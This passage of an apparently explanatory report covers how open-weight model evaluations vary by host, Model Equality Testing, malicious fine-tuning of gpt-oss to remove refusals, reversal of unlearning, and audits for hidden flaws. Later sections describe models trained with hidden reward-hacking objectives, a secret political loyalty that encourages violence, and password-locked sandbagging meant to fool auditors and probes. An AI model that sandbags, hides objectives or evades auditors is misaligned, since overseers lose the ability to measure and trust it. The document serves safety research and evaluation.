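| Direct access to the accelerators (added in March) | The evaluator can run other software, such as tools for inspecting activations |

The first two requirements are hard to meet together. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that hosts were noticeably worse at serving the recent model GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. It adds that new models usually have bugs that disappear over time. A host that sets up a model within days of its release does so when mistakes are most likely.

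### How the same weights give different answers

Some differences come from numerical precision. To save memory and money, a host can quantize a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every token, and these changes can add up over a long answer. But sometimes the developer chooses the low precision. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit weights, so a host that serves it in 4 bits is following the original.

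The sampling settings also matter, because the software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. The "temperature", *T*, controls how much the software favours more likely tokens, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. If a model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, a temperature of 1 leaves those figures unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 84.5% and 15.5%. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning.

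Hosts also limit the length of replies. Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. It also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, properly. Vals AI's *GPT OSS 120B* reports a GPQA score for the model and lists the host, Fireworks, and the limit, 32,768 tokens. Because Vals AI gave these details, readers can see that the limit may have cut off some of the longest answers.

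The least visible differences are in the chat template and the parser. The chat template is the code that turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads, and the parser finds tool calls in the model's output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents one such case in detail. An engineer ran the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and sent it about 4,000 test requests from Moonshot. The model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with the 1,286 it had made on Moonshot's own API.

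The engineer traced the shortfall to three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. The model then carried on the conversation as plain text and often never called a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser expected each call to have an identifier in one exact format and threw away calls whose identifiers differed slightly.

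After Moonshot corrected the template, the model made about 1,000 valid calls on vLLM. More than 300 others still failed validation, and in some of them the model called a tool the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that match the available tools. The API also corrects badly formatted identifiers from earlier in the conversation. The 1,286 calls on Moonshot's API therefore depended on these measures as well as the model, so a host could run the weights exactly as published and still score lower.

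### Model Equality Testing

An evaluator who rents access to a model on a company's servers can check the model's output but can't inspect the company's software. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a two-sample problem. The evaluator collects replies to the same prompts from the company and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

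The method measures the distance between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *y* and *y*′ be two independent replies from the trusted copy, *P*, and let *z* and *z*′ be two from the host, *Q*. For each prompt,

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where E is an average over random replies and *k* measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple *k* that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the host is faithful, a reply from the host resembles a reply from the trusted copy as closely as two replies from the trusted copy resemble each other, and the three terms cancel out.

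In the "yes" and "no" example, suppose the trusted copy runs at a temperature of 1 and the host wrongly uses 0.5. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from the host match with probability 0.845² + 0.155² ≈ 0.738, and one from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.638. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.738 − 2 × 0.638 = 0.042. A benchmark that always takes the model's most likely answer would get "yes" from both and miss the difference.

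Samples are small, so the estimated MMD will rarely be exactly zero, even for a faithful host. To allow for chance, the evaluator can pool the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this many times. If almost none of the random splits gives an MMD as large as the original, the host's output is probably different.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and ten replies to each. Its median detection rate for quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When they compared the replies as plain characters, which is all that many APIs return, the test caught every substitution of one model for another except within Meta's Llama family. It could tell Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1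 70B only 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 endpoints, counting only those that differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
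| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection in the paper and did not share the work with any of the hosts before publishing it.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But a flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily perform worse. On a coding benchmark, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The test is best for deciding whether to trust a host, and an evaluator still has to run a benchmark to find out how many points the model loses on that host.

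The main practical difficulty is getting a trusted copy, because someone has to run the weights correctly at least once. For a model as large as K3, this raises the same hardware problem that led the evaluator to rent. But a few hundred replies would be enough, so a short rental of accelerators would do.

The method also works on closed models if the official API supplies the trusted replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to other companies' models. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave detectably different answers from the official versions on both mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. This caution also applies to the 20 Llama endpoints that passed in 2024.

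### How many points a host can cost

The best record of differences between hosts is for gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis ran the model through AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the median scores on 15 August and again five days later. A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host with a copy of the official weights that Artificial Analysis runs itself. A score of 100% means the host matches that copy. For gpt-oss-120b, the index combines tests of tool use, difficult academic questions and reasoning over long documents.

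| Host | AIME score, 15 August 2025 | AIME score, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy relative to the reference copy, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Not listed |

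The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and is not comparable with the AIME scores, which are shares of questions answered correctly. Amazon's 104% is probably due to chance, since a host has no obvious way to improve on the original weights. CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, so its low score is less surprising. DeepInfra, which is not in the table, had two endpoints for the model, at 85% and 98%, and the more accurate one cost less per task. So an evaluator can't rely on a company's name or prices to find a good endpoint.

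Azure's 80% was the result of running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the setting that lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort for gpt-oss. Every request ran at medium, including those from Artificial Analysis, which had asked for high. Epoch AI found a similar fault when it used Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The effort setting got lost on the way, and the model scored the same at all three levels.

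Epoch AI found a wider spread with GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports scores of about 80% on Together and on Fireworks' own API, and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Part of the gap comes from failed requests, which Epoch AI retried up to three times and then marked wrong. It would not normally do this for its published leaderboard. A careful evaluator would notice error messages and rerun those questions, but an ignored effort setting produces plausible, slightly worse answers with no error message.

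### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI has an interest in how other companies run its models, because users blame the model when a host makes a mistake. In 2025 it released a test for companies that host Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announced that the test had been extended to the newer model and described Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across hosts.

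As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sets out, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to the host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's API. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that come where Moonshot's API also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official tool calls that the host also makes. The test combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

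The repaired vLLM set-up had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, for an F1 of 83.6%. On a second measure, 76% of tool calls followed the required format.

Moonshot expanded the test into the Kimi Vendor Verifier when it released Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings. It then runs two image tests, the tool-call test, a coding test that Moonshot has not made public, and AIME 2025. The long answers in AIME expose memory bugs and quantization damage that short answers can hide. Moonshot publishes its own API's scores as targets, including 98.4% on AIME. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before the public does.

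The verifier treats the output of Moonshot's API as correct, but Moonshot sells that API in competition with the hosts it is grading. The API's extra repairs also count in its favour. Most of the test material is public, so a host could tune its service to pass. Model Equality Testing avoids both the reliance on Moonshot's API and the risk of tuning if the evaluator uses private prompts and a copy of the weights, but it can't identify which part of a host's software is broken, as the verifier often can.

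### Whether the host could change a ranking

Differences of this size are enough to reorder models with close scores. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.3% on OTIS-AIME 2025, another mathematics test, and placed second of seven models. Azure's fault lowered gpt-oss's score by 13.3 points on a similar test. The same drop would have put K2 Thinking at 71.0%, in fifth place, behind two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, K2 Thinking led DeepSeek V3.1 by only 1.4 points, so a much smaller drop would have reversed their order. The six-point gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench is also smaller than the drop Azure's fault caused.

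Larger gaps between models' scores are less likely to be caused by hosting problems. GPT-5 beat K2 Thinking by 33.5 points on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Only a failure like the worst that Epoch AI saw would explain a gap that large, and an evaluator who checked for failed requests would probably have noticed such a failure.

Host faults could also distort comparisons between open and closed models, because developers usually serve their closed models themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The team warns that poor hosting may have inflated the gap, especially on private benchmarks. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI all use outside hosts to keep private questions from the developers.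 The warning covers METR's time horizons (estimates of how long a task an AI agent can complete) for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking.

The writers also offer another explanation, that developers of open models train on public benchmark questions or very similar tasks. Raising the public scores in this way would produce the same gap as bad hosting that lowers the private ones. Running a private benchmark on both a rented endpoint and a carefully checked copy of the weights would show how much of the gap comes from hosting.

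### Endpoints that change or disappear

Azure fixed its fault within days of the first AIME results. The fix helped customers, but anyone who had tested gpt-oss there at "high" effort before that had a score for medium effort and could no longer run the old set-up. An evaluator who had recorded only the model and the host would get a different result when repeating the test and not know why.

Hosts also drop models. Gao and colleagues collected samples from Anyscale's endpoints shortly before the company retired them in August 2024, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 Thinking API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* marks that model as deprecated, lists only two hosts for it and recommends the newer Kimi K2.5.

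Model Equality Testing offers some protection against unannounced changes. The evaluator saves a few hundred replies on the day of the test and later compares them with new replies from the same endpoint. If the two sets differ, the old score no longer applies to the service. The method also works on closed models, but it only shows that something has changed and can't restore the old version.

An evaluator who has a model's weights can go back to an old version, but to repeat a result exactly, they also need to have saved the chat template, the sampling settings and the version of the serving software. Kimi K2's chat template is in the same Hugging Face repository as the model, and Moonshot changed it after the engineer's vLLM tests. Someone who downloads the model today gets the same weights with a different template, and would not reproduce the 218 tool calls.

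## gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5: tests that change the weights

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as their developers supplied them. But anyone with suitable hardware can train a model further once its weights are public, and the dangerous version may be one its developer never made. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this as a reason open models carry a different kind of risk. Attackers can fine-tune a released model to stop it refusing or to make it better at something harmful, and OpenAI can't add protections afterwards or withdraw access.

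To find out what such attackers could achieve, an evaluator has to train the model too. If θ stands for the released weights and S for the score on a test of some dangerous ability, the evaluator wants to know

W(*B*) = max S(θ′), over all weights θ′ that training can reach from θ with resources *B*

where *B* covers money, data and skill. A fixed endpoint only gives the evaluator S(θ). Better prompts may bring out more of what the model can already do, but they can't show how much it would gain from training.

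Some developers of closed models sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains and hosts the resulting model. NTIA, a US telecommunications policy agency, notes that users can get around a closed model's safeguards this way. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that did this to GPT-3.5 with a handful of examples. A successful attack through such a service shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed one is hard to interpret because the developer chooses the training method and may reject the data. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found these services less useful for research on fine-tuning, and most of the fine-tuning studies it examined needed the weights.

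### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars.

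A budget of $1 million is large for further training. Training gpt-oss-120b originally took 2.1 million hours on H100 accelerators. At an assumed $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or about 24% of the original run.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They ran it on the software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. The researchers then trained the model further to try to improve its ability in one of the two fields.

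OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for each field. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so the researchers used it as their main comparison. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them.

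| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
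| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures that experts have used | Lower | Significantly higher |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After the training, it exceeded the expert score of about 20%. An evaluator with only the released model's answers would have learned about its refusals but almost nothing about its knowledge. The model did lack ability in finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it still fell short of human experts after the researchers added training data aimed at that weakness.

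SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

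Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing, which had helped in biology, gave the model useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too soon. The model had already received extensive training in this kind of work before its release.

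An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would help, the researchers fitted the following curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt, and α allows for repeated failures on the same challenges. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If *p* were 20%, for example, a model's overall success rate would pass 75% after seven attempts with α at 1, but only after about 440 with α at 0.3. From their fit, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They thought an attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that number, but that it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

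### The release decision and the outside review

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to noticeably advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

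The comparison was cautious in that the other open models had no malicious fine-tuning and mostly no web browsing, so the study underestimated their worst case and made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. But the result also depended on timing. According to OpenAI, the release of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 partway through the study confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. Wallace and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on this comparison can release a slightly more capable model each time a competitor does, and they recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

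Outsiders checked the method before the release but did not rerun the tests. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and counted eight that OpenAI had implemented, including five of the six METR considered most urgent.

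METR said OpenAI only partly addressed its sixth request, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outside readers can check the claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they have to take OpenAI's word that both models were below High. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and says its conclusions did not change.

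### Whether changed weights predict failures under prompting

A test that changes the weights may also be informative about models whose weights stay private. Che and colleagues investigated whether such a test can predict how a model will respond to prompts nobody has tried.

The researchers applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for 65 in all. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the weights or internal activations. The table shows how the best version from each of four methods scored on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

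| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best prompt attack on Representation Rerouting gained two points, while changing the model internally gained 40. Someone testing with prompts alone would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tamper Attack Resistance held up better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

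Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could predict the results of attacks that an evaluator had not foreseen, using the prompt attacks as stand-ins. On 64 of the 65 models, the more effective of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then contributed a private prompt attack whose details most of the researchers did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

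An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously how badly a model might fail under prompts. The estimate can be far too high, as the gap between two and 40 points shows, so it would poorly measure the current risk from a hosted model that users can only prompt. Milder changes to the weights, such as training on harmless text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Adding results from attacks on the weights and activations to results from prompts also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. In one comparison, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

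The evidence comes from 65 versions of one small model. Nearly all of them come in groups of eight, each group from a single training run, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained versions would be. Che and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine other versions of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine versions were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

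### How far the result depends on the tester

A low score after malicious fine-tuning could mean that the model is hard to make dangerous, or that the testers trained it poorly. No tester can try every kind of training, so any real attempt gives a lower bound on W(*B*). Another team might have got further than Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They also did not put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

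The objection is weaker when an attacker only needs to restore an ability the model already has. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps to reverse each unlearning method that had left the model usable, and they recovered more than 30 points each time. OpenAI's researchers needed only mild adjustments to remove refusals from gpt-oss without harming its other abilities. If the work is this easy, competent testers should reach similar answers, and an outside team doesn't need OpenAI's resources.

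Adding a new ability takes much more skill, and there the objection is a serious one. When OpenAI's cyber training produced little improvement, the researchers tried other approaches, including having the model imitate successful solutions and choose among several possible next steps. None gained more than four points. That is decent evidence that gpt-oss was near the limit of what methods available in 2025 could achieve, although one company made all the attempts. METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights.

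Real attackers differ in skill and budget, so a worst-case score is useful only for a stated kind of attacker. OpenAI described the attacker it assumed, so readers can judge whether it is realistic. The score will also become outdated as training methods improve, because anyone can still apply the new methods to the released weights.

Comparing models requires putting the same effort into each one, which OpenAI did not have the capacity to do. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of attacks and defences for such comparisons. It measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps, so a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason does not count as a serious threat.

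### What the same test would take for Kimi K2.5

OpenAI tested Kimi K2 only as Moonshot released it, so its study gives no worst-case figure for the Kimi models. Anyone who downloads the weights of a later Kimi model, such as K2.5, can train it without Moonshot's permission or a filter on the training data, though hardware is a more serious obstacle.

gpt-oss-120b is a download of about 65 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. Training needs far more memory than running the model, because the computer must also store a correction for every weight and a record of past corrections. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1,870 gigabytes for the 116.8 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b. That would take 24 accelerators, not counting working memory. The download of Kimi K2 Thinking, the predecessor of K2.5, is about nine times as large, and training it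 with the same method would take roughly 200 accelerators.

Cheaper methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. They may be enough to find out what a Kimi model knows once it stops refusing. To learn how much further training could teach it, an outside team would also need specialist data and experienced staff. OpenAI had internal biology datasets and its own training software. It did not release the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so outsiders could not start from them.

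### Few developers run these tests

A developer can run all of these tests before a release, when the results can still affect the decision, but most developers appear not to. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks particular to open weights. They propose four standards of "proportional evaluation", labelled PE1 to PE4. They also reviewed how 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

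Casper worked on both the study of unlearned models and the RAND standards, so the standards come partly from someone who already favoured deeper testing of open models. The review may also have missed tests that developers kept private, though it would take a great many of these to change its overall finding. Government evaluators have not consistently run tests that change the weights either. CAISI, for example, did not fine-tune GLM-5.2.

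The US government also has a voluntary programme for reviewing models before release, but has published little about it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to the programme's apparent exclusion of open-weight models. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, defends the exclusion. It argues that a review suits closed models because the developer controls a specific version and its safeguards, whereas an open-weight model starts to change once it is published.

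While OpenAI could still decide to keep the gpt-oss weights private, it specified an attacker and estimated how far that attacker could get. It did not try to predict every version that people might later make, and no review could cover them all.

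## Audits that gave different teams different access to the same model

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can't fine-tune it, read its activations or examine its training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that these limits prevent a rigorous audit. Other researchers have since tested that claim by hiding a flaw in a model and asking auditors with different kinds of access to find it. Deeper access often helped, but some tools that read a model's internals led auditors to pursue flaws that weren't there.

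### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor. They can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Their results depend on the questions they choose, and a developer who learns the questions can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. A model's explanations of its own decisions are often false. Finally, a list of bad replies is little help to a developer trying to repair the model.

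With the weights, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for attacks. The auditor can also look for knowledge in the activations, even if it doesn't appear in a reply. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than sample conversations would be.

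Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which published a summary under the same title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The summary adds that an auditor should want to know why a model behaves well, because good behaviour is more reassuring when it is for the right reasons.

*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by mathbabe, a blogger who audits algorithms, disagrees and answers the five reasons one by one. It argues that auditors should establish whether a system harms people and leave engineers to find the cause, and that an auditor who also earned money from repairs would have a conflict of interest. Instead of guessing at inputs, the blogger uses records of how a system has treated real people. This works for a system already in use, but a model awaiting release has no such records.

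*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the model's replies show how the system would behave in practice. That reasoning holds only if the model behaves the same way in an audit as in use.

### Weights or training data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with varying access looked for the objective and three found it.

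Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, add that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. This is good evidence that access to the weights can help. But the success of three of the four teams does not show how much it helped, because a team that also has the training data can search it for suspicious documents without looking inside the model. All four teams also audited the same model, so their successes are evidence from only one case.

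Lamerton and Roger's own experiment shows more clearly what the data can contribute. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger.

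They then audited the models with five prompting methods, collecting 30 replies for each method and model. The methods included direct questioning and prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply. None of the methods found the secret loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have one, or when the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty but not whom it served. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%.

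Zero detections in 30 replies could occur with a true detection rate as high as about 12%, and perhaps higher here because the replies came from only ten prompts. But every method scored zero on every model, which is fairly convincing evidence that the methods failed overall.

Reading the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger gave samples of 100 training conversations to Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. It picked out planted conversations even when they made up 3.125% of the data, but its ratings became less precise as the share fell. At 3.125%, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one planted conversation.

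These conversations encouraged violence, so they were easy to recognise, but a subtler loyalty might not stand out in the data. The experiment included no white-box audits, so it can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. That question matters more for auditors of open-weight models, because they can often get the weights but not the training data.

### The sandbagging game

UK AISI ran a game in which one team of auditors received more access partway through (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models sandbagged and on which tests. Unlike the audit by Marks and colleagues, the game included models with no hidden problem, so the blue team could lose by making false accusations.

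The red team needed sandbaggers whose true ability they could prove, so they used password-locking. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a particular signal. For the sandbagger named Cedar, the signal was a string of reserved tokens before the system prompt. For Oak, it was two-space indents in the tool descriptions instead of the usual four. Cedar sandbagged on many of the tests, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag puzzles. The red team also trained harmless but odd habits into some of the models to attract suspicion.

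In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They did not learn their results between the phases. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase, with training |
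|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on capture-the-flag puzzles; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, they correctly changed their minds about Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak. Their final score of two out of five was poor, since tossing a coin for each model would do at least as well 81% of the time. The percentages probably overstate the blue team's confidence, because the rules required them to put at least 90% on each sandbagger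 to win.

Most of the first-phase mistakes came from black-box methods. Yew was a copy of the model that the blue team was using as a trusted reference, with extra layers to make it look larger. The team still found Yew's behaviour suspicious, because they expected it to be more capable than the reference. They also looked for models whose scores rose sharply under new system prompts, but innocent models often gained at least as much as Cedar, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task.

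Black-box methods had worked better in an easier trial game, where they identified one of two sandbaggers, gave moderate grounds for suspecting the other and produced no false alarms. One of those sandbaggers had learned from examples produced by a model instructed to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model's genuine mistakes, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

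The activations gave better evidence. The blue team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell honest from dishonest statements using the model's activations. The probes gave Cedar raised deception scores on many tests. But they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and they made Maple look suspicious because the blue team had compared its scores with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The blue team couldn't separate the true signals from the false ones, so it largely disregarded the probes, including the correct result for Cedar. The rules had also made deception easier for the probes to detect by forbidding the red team to train its models against white-box detectors.

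Training was the most effective method. The blue team trained a model on one correct answer from a stronger model, then measured how much its score rose on the same test. Cedar's scores jumped on the tests where it had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game and raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the blue team continued to suspect it.

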